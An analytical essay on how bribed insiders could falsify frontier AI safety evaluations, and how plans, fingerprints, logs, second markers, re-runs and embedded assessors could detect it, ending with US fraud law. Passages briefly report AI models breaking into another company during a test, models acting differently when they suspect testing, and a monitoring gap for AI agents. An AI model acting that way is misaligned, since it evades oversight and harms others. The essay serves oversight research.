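If the chance of detection is 20%, an employee who would lose $3 million if caught would want a bribe of more than $600,000 (0.2 × $3 million). A contractor who would lose $60,000 would want more than $12,000.

| Chance of detection | Smallest tempting bribe, $60,000 at stake | Smallest tempting bribe, $3 million at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $600 | $30,000 |
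| 5% | $3,000 | $150,000 |
| 20% | $12,000 | $600,000 |
| 50% | $30,000 | $1.5 million |

A stake of $3 million is realistic for some staff. The shares OpenAI gave Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging its conference room, and two years of his pay add up to almost $3 million.

A bribe in Check Point's price range of $3,000 to $15,000 would tempt the contractor unless the chance of detection was at least 25%, but it would not tempt the employee even if the chance were 1%. An ordinary criminal would therefore do better to approach contractors, as the people who stole from Coinbase apparently did. A foreign state or a trader with a large bet could afford to bribe either. In the invented case of the trader who offered $50,000, a contractor with $60,000 at stake would have refused only if the chance of detection was above 83%.

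In theory, a developer could deter bribery by giving the contractor's scoring work to the employee, because having 50 times as much to lose deters as much as being 50 times as likely to be caught. But shares may not solve the problem, because a shareholder may want a reassuring result even without a bribe. Third-party evaluators are useful partly because they don't own such shares. Raising the chance of detection makes more sense for them and for contractors.

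The formula also assumes that a detected insider keeps the bribe. If the insider has to give it up, the bribe is worth taking only if (1 − chance) × bribe > chance × loss. At a 20% chance of detection, the minimum rises from $12,000 to $15,000 for the contractor and from $600,000 to $750,000 for the employee. Bribers also may not pay. Kriuchkov promised to pay the Tesla employee only after the software was in place, and the employee could hardly have sued him for the money.

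Deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be caught, so a secret monitor deters nobody until it catches someone and others hear of it. On the day news of the CrowdStrike dismissal broke, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters posted a message that Unit 42 interpreted as an attempt to calm potential recruits. The hackers evidently thought that one publicised case could put people off. A developer that quietly dismisses a bribed evaluator loses this deterrent effect.

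The calculation leaves out several things that matter at least as much as money:

- **Prison.** Suppose that detection always led to a year in prison, and that both people would pay $200,000 to avoid it. The contractor's minimum would rise from $12,000 to $52,000, but the employee's only from $600,000 to $640,000. The threat of prosecution may therefore do most to deter people with little else to lose, provided that prosecutors can reach them.
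- **Coercion.** A government that threatens someone's relatives has made refusal costly, and that person might tamper with a test for nothing.
- **Ideology and grievance.** Someone who thinks that a model must not be released, or must be released at once, needs no payment, and the ByteDance intern apparently received none.
- **Loyalty.** At a 20% chance of detection, $1 million should tempt anyone with less than $5 million at stake. The Tesla employee reported the offer.

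The last of these is encouraging, but relying on it would be rash. People who refuse such offers and call the police appear in press releases, but nobody knows how many others have accepted and kept quiet.

### Checks, declarations and limits on access

Employers usually begin with background checks. These can reveal false qualifications, convictions and sometimes debts, but only those that exist at the time of hiring. TrendAI's researchers found that workers rarely join a company intending to betray it and that criminals persuade them over time, perhaps because of money troubles or discontent. In November 2025 US prosecutors indicted three cybersecurity professionals for extorting companies with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware gangs focus on winning hearts and minds* reports that, according to the Justice Department, the three specialised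 in responding to attacks and negotiating ransoms, and one got involved because he was in debt. A background check made years earlier might not have found that debt.

A 2023 forum post, *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, recommends screening applicants for traits such as deceitfulness and coldness, but later says that candidates can hide these traits and that such screening is impractical. It favors relying on colleagues to notice when someone is struggling with money, health or family trouble. This seems a good way to spot debts and discontent, but it would do little against a well-paid person who receives one discreet payment.

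A declaration of outside income asks staff to list second jobs, investments and business ties. A bribed insider will leave the bribe out, but the employer can compare the declaration with public information, and a false declaration may be easier to prove than a bribe. Linwei Ding, for example, hid his Chinese company from Google but appeared at an investor conference as the company's chief executive. If Google had required a declaration each year and searched the Chinese internet for the names of staff with sensitive access, it might have noticed him before he booked his flight. A drawback of such searches is that someone has to decide whose names to look up.

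To deter insiders from betting on what they know, a developer can forbid staff and contractors to trade on prediction markets about its models or in its competitors' shares. Such a ban removes the simplest way to profit from a test result, and it lets the employer act on a bet without proving that the person altered anything. But it cannot stop a trader from paying an evaluator in cash, and an employer cannot easily see an account held in a relative's name. In the Spagnuolo case, FBI investigators needed Polymarket's help to trace the payments.

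Limiting access probably does more than any of these, because it reduces what one bribe can buy. If a second person must approve every change to a score, the buyer has to recruit two people. Suppose half of those approached would refuse and tell their employer. Needing a second accomplice then cuts the buyer's chance of success from one in two to one in four. Splitting up the work has a similar effect. In the invented case, the contractor needed to hide at least 10 of the model's 60 successes to bring the score down to the limit. If ten markers each received 20 of the 200 tasks at random, each would see about six successes. The trader would then usually need to bribe at least two markers, and two would have to fail nearly every answer that deserved to pass.

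The trader would also have to find out who the markers were, so a developer can keep their names confidential and assign them shortly before a test begins. These precautions take time, and testers already complain that developers give them days to do weeks of work. Developers usually drop second approvals first when a release is late, so a developer that wants to keep them should probably make the release impossible without them.

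Reporting channels can stop a bribe before anyone accepts it. The Tesla case ended well because the employee reported Kriuchkov. When the Medusa ransomware gang offered Joe Tidy, the BBC's cybersecurity correspondent, 15% of a future ransom for access to his computer, and then a larger share, he refused and the story became public. People may hesitate to come forward if they have already met the briber twice or accepted a dinner, so employers have to keep reports confidential and be lenient about such contact. The forum post also recommends that employers state plainly whether a confidentiality agreement restricts what junior staff may report, and treat most reports about colleagues as a reason to offer help. A reward might also work. If the contractor in the table could earn $10,000 by reporting a genuine approach, they would want a bribe above $22,000 instead of $12,000. The danger is that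 people would invent approaches to collect the reward.

These channels do nothing about insiders who go looking for a buyer. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the security company Flashpoint counted about 34 dark web posts a day concerning insider access, and 75% came from insiders offering to sell it, according to TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?*. Some of those sellers may be frauds with nothing to sell, and Flashpoint has a commercial interest in threats of this kind. But even if half the posts were fake, insiders would still sometimes make the first move.

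### Why monitoring mostly flags innocent people

Monitoring software looks for unusual behaviour, such as large downloads, odd working hours or records opened without a reason. It has caught people at Coinbase, where the security team detected the support workers in the 2025 campaign and, according to TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised*, a contractor who had improperly opened the records of about 30 customers. Catching bribed insiders is difficult for an AI developer because they are rare, if there are any.

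Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees and contractors, three of whom have taken bribes. Its monitor catches 80% of the guilty and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent. On average, it will flag 2.4 guilty people and about 30 innocent ones, so a flagged person has about a 93% chance of being innocent. If nobody has taken a bribe, it will still flag about 30 people, all of them innocent.

Repeated monitoring makes this worse. If the developer runs the monitor every month and the false alarms fall at random, about 11% of innocent staff, or 340 people, will come under suspicion at least once in a year. In practice, the false alarms would fall repeatedly on people who work at night, travel often or call family abroad.

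A stricter setting helps only up to a point. If it cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% but caught only half of the guilty, the monitor would flag about three innocent people and miss one or two of the three guilty ones. Watching fewer people would be better. Suppose only 60 of the 3,000 can change a result that a release depends on, and the three bribed insiders are among them. Applied to those 60, the original monitor would flag on average 2.4 guilty people and 0.6 innocent ones, so about four in five flagged people would be guilty. This works only if the developer knows who the 60 are, which is another reason to keep the number small.

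The response to an alarm matters as much as its accuracy. If a flag leads to an interrogation, 30 innocent people a month will find the company intolerable, and staff who have raised safety concerns may suspect retaliation. The forum post warns that extreme monitoring damages privacy, trust and wellbeing, and discontented staff are easier to bribe. If a second marker instead checks some of the flagged person's recent work, a false alarm takes up a few hours and nobody is accused.

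For evaluations, monitoring people seems less promising than checking their results. The insiders at Coinbase and CrowdStrike gave themselves away by opening records they did not need or sending out pictures of a screen. A corrupt scorer has a good reason to open every transcript and changes only a mark. The thieves at TaskUs also had to steal repeatedly. If each photograph had carried a 1% chance of detection, a worker who took 200 would have had an 87% chance of being caught. An evaluator may need to cheat only once, so the developer has far fewer chances to notice.

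### Protecting secrets and protecting results

Much of the published security advice for frontier developers is about theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the research institute RAND (2026), lists 44 ways an attacker might obtain the techniques behind a model and describes five levels of protection against increasingly capable attackers. The third level adds insider-risk controls and formal classification of information. The top two could require intensive vetting, isolated buildings and limits on travel and remote work. The central idea is compartmentalisation, which means people can see only what they need for their work.

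Compartments give a briber fewer targets because fewer people can reach a test, but they also mean that fewer people can see when something is wrong with it. If three people know how a biology test was scored and one of them has taken money, the developer depends on the other two to catch it. A developer that applied RAND's advice to its evaluation team would need to make an exception for someone outside the compartment who could re-mark the answers.

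*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and broader RAND study, examined seven US security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and set out four approaches for AI. In the strictest, the government uses inspections and penalties to enforce standards for preventing theft, misuse or compromise. In the mildest, developers cooperate voluntarily and might get more access to the government's personnel vetting programmes. A falsified test could count as a compromise, but the study again emphasises security against attackers, and a vetting programme would help more against spies than against a contractor with a gambling debt.

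In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) name sabotage, including corrupting evaluations, as one of the main harms an insider could cause. They want developers to report how they vet people for high-risk roles, how often staff break security rules, how many people have each kind of access, whether sensitive operations need several people's approval, and whether employees who think someone is targeting them can report it confidentially. Developers would give these details to regulators in confidence, because publishing them might help a malicious insider.

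Most of those measures would make bribery harder. But Delaney and colleagues want developers to count the people who may use, retrain or copy models, so a developer could answer every question without disclosing how many people, acting alone, can change a test score. Delaney and colleagues also treat benchmark scores as evidence of how much damage an insider could do with a model, and a bribed evaluator could have falsified those scores. Asking the same questions about evaluation records would easily close the gap.

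The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models binds only the companies that sign it. It requires them to protect against insider threats, and Delaney and colleagues quote a clause that includes sabotage "carried out by models". Sabotage by a bribed person presumably falls under the general duty, but a company could read the clause as mainly about AI systems that misbehave.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework states that safeguards need to withstand malicious people inside the company as well as outside it. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its protections for ASL-3, a tier in its safety framework, did not cover sophisticated insiders, because defending against them would take more security than it had achieved. Delaney and colleagues give insiders who work with a foreign intelligence service as an example of this kind of threat. A contractor who takes $12,000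 from a trader is much easier to stop, and Anthropic's admission would not excuse a developer for failing to do so.

### The dispute over foreign staff

The most contentious question about vetting is whether developers should treat foreign employees differently. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at US developers from the most advanced models, but industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security.

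There are good reasons for extra caution. A foreign government can offer an employee a career at home, as Ding's and Alfozan's cases show in different ways, and it can put pressure on relatives whom US police cannot protect. The threat of lost earnings does not deter someone in that position. US export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person as an export to that person's country, and a test of whether a model can help make a weapon may release that kind of information to whoever runs it.

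Developers cannot easily investigate these risks on their own. California law requires an employer that commissions certain background reports from an outside firm to tell the employee in writing, get written consent and let the employee request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the candidate.

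The objection to a ban is that US developers depend on the people it would exclude. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, found that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 had been born or educated abroad. Many of them are presumably US citizens now, so a ban would affect fewer than 70%, but China actively recruits such researchers and would welcome those who left. Nationality is also a very poor indicator of who has been bribed. If 1,000 of a developer's 3,000 staff were foreign nationals and all three bribed insiders were among them, a ban would remove 997 innocent people to stop those three.

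Just Security proposes vetting staff according to their access. Most foreign employees would need only immigration-status and government watch-list checks. Those who query unreleased models or run biological, chemical or hacking evaluations would be asked about travel, continuing contacts and financial ties abroad. The few who could copy a model or disable its safeguards would undergo something closer to a government security clearance, which considers financial vulnerability as well as foreign influence. The government could do the counterintelligence work and send the developer only a recommendation. Congress could override the California rules for a few sensitive jobs. Even with this vetting, developers might have to exclude Chinese nationals from some weapons-related evaluations, because US arms-export rules include a policy of denying licences for them.

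Graduated vetting is the better of the two approaches for protecting test results because it examines the finances of the people who run dangerous evaluations. Its weakness is that it starts from foreign nationality. A hostile government might prefer to approach one of its own citizens, but a rival company or a trader might well choose an American contractor in debt. A developer that wanted reliable results would ask everyone who can change a score the same questions about their finances.

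## How can a test show that someone tampered with it?

Watching staff gives a developer little chance of catching an evaluator who cheats only once. Checking the evaluation itself gives a better chance because, to go undetected, a false score has to match the plan, transcripts and model the developer kept, as well as any later run of the same test. Five checks make a mismatch easier to find: a test plan fixed in advance, logs that reveal any alteration, a fingerprint of the exact model tested, a second person's approval for changes to scores, and an independent re-run.

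### Secrets get more protection than results

Security specialists usually want a computer system to have confidentiality (outsiders cannot read its secrets), integrity (nobody can change it without permission) and availability (it works when people need it). Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argue that both companies and governments neglect integrity. Companies protect availability without prompting because outages lose them customers. For confidentiality, RAND has published a detailed report on protecting model weights, though developers have only partly implemented it. Banerjee and Aarne found nothing comparable for integrity that lists the likely attacks, defines levels of protection and recommends defences.

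Banerjee and Aarne worry mainly about someone poisoning a model's training data. Their definition of integrity covers the model, its training data and the computers that train and run it, but does not mention test results. Their argument applies at least as well to test results, though. They expect benchmarks to reveal a model that someone has deliberately made worse, and one of their four lines of defence includes testing the model's behaviour. A bribed tester would undermine both. Banerjee and Aarne accept that integrity failures can also damage a company's reputation, but this incentive is weak for evaluations, because a false score causes no outage and may never come to light.

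Proposed remedies include tamper-proof logs, insider-threat programmes and voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The guidance could easily cover evaluation records too.

### Fixing the plan and the model

A plan written before the model answers any questions protects the running, scoring and analysis of a test from people who have seen some of the results. The plan sets out the number of tasks and attempts, how long the model may work, which runs count, how to treat refusals, and what score triggers which safeguard. The developer then gives a copy to someone outside the evaluation team. If the rule for refusals is on file, a bribed analyst facing a borderline result like Astra's on the tacit-knowledge test cannot choose a more convenient rule after seeing the numbers.

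Evaluators don't always state a hypothesis before they run a test. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests for "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The institute found that many relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. It was criticising poor science, not alleging fraud, but it is hard to show that an analyst manipulated a test that had no stated hypothesis. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outside assessors should start from a developer's stated safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. This would also settle what is being tested before anyone sees the results.

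A plan doesn't help if a corrupt person writes it, because they can choose tasks that don't measure the danger. Everyone can then follow the plan honestly and still get a misleading score. Honest testers also sometimes have to depart from a plan, as OpenAI did when it retired its flawed protein test. So the plan needs a rule for exceptions, such as requiring a dated note that gives the reason, and the report should include the score with and without the change.

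A fingerprint protects the preparation of the model for testing. It is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file, and changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string. If the tester records the fingerprint of the model they tested and the developer records the fingerprint of the model it sells, anyone can compare the two. A fingerprint would distinguish the two variants of GPT-6.2 Astra whose refusal rates differed so much in SecureBio's tests. The fingerprint needs to cover filters, instructions and tools as well as the weights, because they also affect what a model does.

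Most outside testers cannot calculate a model's fingerprint because they can only send the model questions over the internet and read its answers. A bribed engineer who connected them to the wrong snapshot could also give them a false fingerprint. It would be safer if the developer's software calculated the fingerprint automatically and attached it to every answer.

The developer's own staff might also see the questions early and leak them. Google DeepMind has piloted a method in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to a post by three of its researchers quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A Google employee could not sell those questions or train a model on them. But Google would also find it harder to check whether the evaluator had marked the answers fairly, so a corrupt evaluator could more easily go undetected.

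### Logs and second approvals

Logs protect the running and scoring of a test, but an administrator can edit an ordinary log. The software can reveal edits, though not prevent them, by putting in each entry a fingerprint of the entry before it. Changing an old entry then breaks the chain of fingerprints from that point on. A determined administrator could recalculate the whole chain, so the developer should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor.

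The contractor in the invented case didn't need to edit any log, because the marks were already false when they were logged. The log can expose them only because it also contains the model's answers, and only if someone reads those answers. Google, for example, was slow to read its records of Ding's uploads.

Logs also cover only what their designers thought to record. In March 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reviewed part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), METR found a flaw that could have left some of the agents' activity unmonitored, and described it as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

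Requiring a second person to approve changes to scores protects scoring and reporting. This check would have missed the contractor too, who never changed a score. To catch false first marks, two people have to mark the same answers without seeing each other's work, but they don't have to do this for every answer. If a second marker re-marks 20 of the 200 answers at random, the sample has an 89% chance of including at least one of the contractor's 20 false marks. One disagreement does not prove tampering, but it is a good reason to re-mark the other 180.

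An approver may also sign off on a change to the scoring software without reading it. Even reviewers who read research code miss much of the deliberate tampering in it, so approval is weaker protection than scoring the test a second time, separately.

### What a re-run can prove

In an independent re-run, someone else gives the model the same test again. The model in the invented case really succeeds on 30% of tasks, so an honest re-run should produce about 60 successes out of 200 against the 40 that the contractor reported. Both scores depend partly on luck. The standard error measures how far apart two honest scores typically fall by chance:

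√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.043

The two scores average 0.25 and differ by 0.10, or about 2.3 standard errors. Without tampering, two runs of the same model would differ by at least this much about one time in 50.

This result is suspicious but not conclusive, and the re-run could turn out less helpful. Statisticians commonly treat a gap as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The re-run would need at least 57 successes to reach that mark, and it would fall short about 30% of the time. (The formula treats every task as an equally weighted coin toss. If both runs use the same 200 tasks, hard tasks stay hard and luck matters less, so the true evidence would be somewhat stronger.)

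A more careful contractor would have hidden only the 10 successes needed to reach the limit, and would be much harder to catch. The gap between 25% and 30% is about 1.1 standard errors, and honest runs differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. A longer re-run would not solve the problem, because even if an auditor knew that the model's real rate was 30%, an honest run of 200 tasks would still score 25% or less about 7% of the time.

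Re-marking the original answers removes this uncertainty. The transcripts contain 60 successes, the contractor reported 50, and luck cannot explain the difference. If someone tampered at the scoring stage, re-marking is cheaper and more convincing than a re-run. But it cannot detect that a tester made too little effort, because the answers themselves are bad. A re-run can, if the new tester makes a proper effort. Neither method detects badly chosen tasks, and a re-run on the wrong model snapshot will reproduce the wrong score.

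A re-run can also correct the decision without proof of tampering. About 93% of honest re-runs would score above the 25% limit, and the developer would then have to hold back the release whatever it believed about the contractor.

### How many tests to repeat

Developers run many tests and can rarely repeat them all before a release. If a developer has run 50 tests, someone has altered two of them, and an auditor re-runs 10 at random, the chance of missing both altered tests is 40/50 × 39/49, or about 64%. The chance of picking at least one is therefore about 36%. The auditor would have to re-run 28 tests to raise it above 80%.

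Those figures assume that a re-run always exposes an altered test. In the invented case, a re-run would expose one about 70% of the time, and the last column of the table uses that rate.

| Tests re-run, out of 50 | Chance of catching an altered test if re-runs always expose it | Chance if they expose it 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 26% |
| 20 | 64% | 48% |
| 28 | 81% | 63% |
| 40 | 96% | 81% |

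Re-running more tests produces more false alarms. If an auditor re-runs 28 tests that nobody has tampered with, there is about a 76% chance that at least one will show a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors. An auditor who accused someone after every such gap would usually accuse an innocent person.

It would be better to concentrate the re-runs on tests that could change the release decision. Suppose there are only 12 of these among the 50, and they include the two altered tests, since nobody would pay to alter the others. Seven re-runs chosen at random from the 12 would have an 85% chance of including at least one altered test, which is better than 28 chosen from the full set. The evaluation team must not know in advance which seven the auditor will choose, and the developer must give the auditor enough time.

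### Innocent reasons for a gap

When a re-run gives a different score, the two evaluators may have used different settings. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that some hacking tests deliberately use custom settings and weaker safeguards because they measure what a model can do, not how the public version behaves. One evaluator may also have written better prompts or let the model work longer. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluations, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the sources of variation multiply as testers move from single models to systems of several AI agents.

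The evaluators may also have tested different versions. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's explicit remarks about being in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training. A re-run on the finished model might therefore contradict an honest result from a few weeks earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the related point that tests of the final version cannot catch problems that arise earlier in development. Nobody can repeat a test fairly unless the developer keeps the snapshot it tested.

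Models that suspect they are being tested can behave differently, though not always better. OpenAI reports in *How we measure alignment* that models that often reasoned about a test's purpose heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Someone who compared the test with records of real use might wrongly conclude that an insider had tampered with the test to make the model look worse.

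To tell these explanations apart, an auditor should first repeat the test with the original snapshot, settings and prompts. If the gap disappears, the auditor can stop looking for false marks and ask who chose the settings, and when. If the gap remains, the pattern of the marks may help. In the invented case, the contractor made 20 errors, each time marking a success as a failure. If a careless marker were equally likely to err in either direction, the chance of all 20 errors going that way would be about one in a million.

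Some innocent errors also run in one direction. A strict marker rejects too many answers, but will probably be strict on other tests too. Faulty software may always misread the same kind of answer, but then the affected answers will have something in common. The case for tampering is stronger if only one person's marks are wrong, if the errors fit no recognisable type of answer, or if that person changed marks after learning how close the score was to the limit.

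### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer, with continuing access to its staff and systems. The assessor can compare the developer's account of a test with the records behind it, which most outside testers never see. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors stay permanently, have the same access as employees who do similar work, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Under their proposal, assessors could also see records such as the developer's own evaluation results from different points in training.

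Two short trials came first. For its March review at Anthropic, METR had one person work for three weeks. In July and August 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, researchers from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. The team acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

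Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support. Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR. The pledge is voluntary, and an auditor need not be embedded.

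Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, in charge of the work. In October, Anthropic also gave six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the step but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

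OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models secretly work against their developers. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training. Transluce, a nonprofit, has a six-week pilot to review OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

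The embedded assessors have much narrower access than employees. Apollo's team can discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that "nobody has access to internal Slack," the company's messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

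By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were disputing their arrangement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that this was only the initial access, that Meinke had misrepresented it, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

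Transluce's project comes closest to a check on tampering, because its staff can read transcripts from earlier evaluation runs. But according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the team will see only selected evaluations, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. A developer unaware that an employee is corrupt could accidentally leave out the altered test, or ask that employee to choose the examples. Transluce will at least publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

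Limits on publication matter less for bribery than for other problems. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which would want to know if someone had taken money to mislead OpenAI. The restrictions on whom assessors may talk to seem more damaging, since the person most likely to notice an odd score is a colleague of the person who recorded it.

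### More people to bribe

An embedded assessor is also an insider, and someone could try to bribe one, though there is no sign that anyone has. Assessors at a nonprofit, like contractors, probably have less money at stake than the developer's engineers.

Developers have mainly seen assessors as a risk to their secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that the safeguards under discussion included having employees watch the assessors at work and barring them from working at two developers at once. Charnock and colleagues add background checks, company-owned devices, activity logs and cooling-off periods, during which a former assessor may not join a competitor. These measures target leaks, but some would also make bribery harder. A cooling-off period, for example, makes it harder for a rival to reward an assessor for a false alarm with a well-paid job.

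Open payments can also compromise an assessor. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This isn't a bribe, since Anthropic knows about the money, but an assessor that hopes for more business has a reason to be lenient. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, which is sensible but gives the developer some say over who examines it.

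Whether adding an assessor makes bribery easier depends on what the assessor can do alone. Suppose one employee can change a score, and a briber has a 10% chance of being able to buy that employee and the same chance of being able to buy an assessor who independently re-marks the answers. The briber now needs both people to hide a danger, which lowers the chance from 10% to 1%, but needs only one of them to raise a false alarm, which raises the chance from 10% to 19%. The assessor is still worth adding if they can order a re-run but not change the score, because the re-run would probably expose a false alarm within days, while a model with a hidden danger could go on sale.

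The 1% figure assumes that the assessor checks every test. If the assessor checks only one in five, the briber's chance of hiding a danger is 8.2%, and it would still be 8% if nobody could bribe the assessor. At that level of coverage, a developer would gain far more from having more tests checked than from further vetting the people who check them.

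## Which crimes would a bribed insider commit?

Suppose a second marker has found that the contractor in the invented case hid 20 of the model's 60 successes, and bank records show the trader's $50,000 payment. A prosecutor has to find an offence that fits. To apply US law, assume that both people live in California, that they made the deal by email, and that the contractor submitted the marks online.

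Federal law has no general offence of bribing a private employee. Chief Justice Warren Burger noted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Perrin v. United States* (1979) that Congress had chosen not to create one, although it had banned payments to particular people, such as bank officers and contestants on television game shows. Prosecutors have to rely on fraud law or state bribery law.

### Depriving an employer of honest work

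Wire fraud, a scheme to defraud someone by phone, email or other electronic means, carries up to 20 years in prison. Most such schemes target the victim's money or property, so a false test score is a poor fit, because the developer mainly lost accurate information. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that a right to accurate information is not property, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bribery, Kickbacks, and Self-Dealing*. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023). Confidential business information does count as property, so the contractor could face a separate charge for telling the trader the true score. Prosecutors also tried this theory when partners at the accounting firm KPMG obtained a regulator's inspection plans.

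Honest-services fraud does not depend on whether the scheme targeted property. Congress added it in 1988 by defining a scheme to defraud to include a scheme to deprive someone of "the intangible right of honest services". Lower courts disagreed about what those words covered. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld the law but limited it to bribes and kickbacks in breach of a fiduciary duty, a duty to act loyally for someone else.

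Michael Kail's case shows how this works in a private company. Kail ran IT operations at Netflix and took cash and stock options from suppliers whose contracts he signed, according to the IRS's *Former Netflix executive sentenced to 30 months for bribes and kickbacks*. Netflix was the victim of the fraud. A jury convicted him on 28 of 29 counts in 2021. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the convictions in *United States of America v. Michael Kail* (2025), an unpublished ruling that does not bind later courts. The trial judge had told the jurors that they had to find bribes or kickbacks, and conduct capable of influencing Netflix, and that secret payments and undisclosed conflicts of interest were not enough by themselves.

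The contractor's marks would easily pass that last test, because they lowered the score to below the developer's 25% limit. If the true score had been 10% and the contractor had reported 5%, the developer would have released the model anyway. But it would still have wanted to know that someone was paying the contractor, so hiding the payment would probably be enough to pass the test.

The contractor's duty of loyalty to the developer is less certain. In *Skilling* the majority thought that this duty was usually beyond dispute in bribery cases and gave employees as an example. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that its source and content remained unclear. Some earlier judges had traced the duty to jobs that involve discretion. An analyst who decides how to treat refusals has plenty of discretion, but a crowd worker who applies a marking guide under a contract with another company has very little.

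Before *Skilling*, some appeals courts also required prosecutors in private-sector cases to show that the employee could have foreseen economic harm to the employer, and the Supreme Court did not expressly adopt or reject that requirement. The best precedent for a falsified evaluation, *United States v. Frost* (1997), applied it. The Sixth Circuit concluded that professors had committed honest-services fraud by arranging for students to submit plagiarised dissertations, because the university would suffer a business harm if it unknowingly awarded unearned degrees. A developer that unknowingly publishes a false score is in much the same position. The contractor's lawyer might argue that an early release made the developer money, but an intention to expose the victim to a risk of loss can be enough, and releasing a model without the required safeguards creates a risk of lawsuits.

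The scheme does not have to succeed, so the contractor would be guilty even if a colleague caught the false marks before the release. The trader would be guilty too, despite owing the developer no duty of loyalty, because courts have long held outsiders responsible for scheming with a disloyal employee. Companies can also be liable. In *USA v. Shen Zhen New World I, LLC* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld a real estate company's convictions on three counts of honest-services fraud and one of bribery.

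An insider who falsifies results to win a personal bet may not be guilty of honest-services fraud. In *Skilling*, the government asked the Supreme Court to include undisclosed self-dealing in the offence, meaning cases where employees secretly use their position for their own financial benefit, and the court refused. If the contractor had placed the bet personally and falsified the marks to win it, there would have been no bribe, so prosecutors would need another charge, such as the commodities fraud charge they brought against Spagnuolo, the Google engineer who allegedly bet for his own profit.

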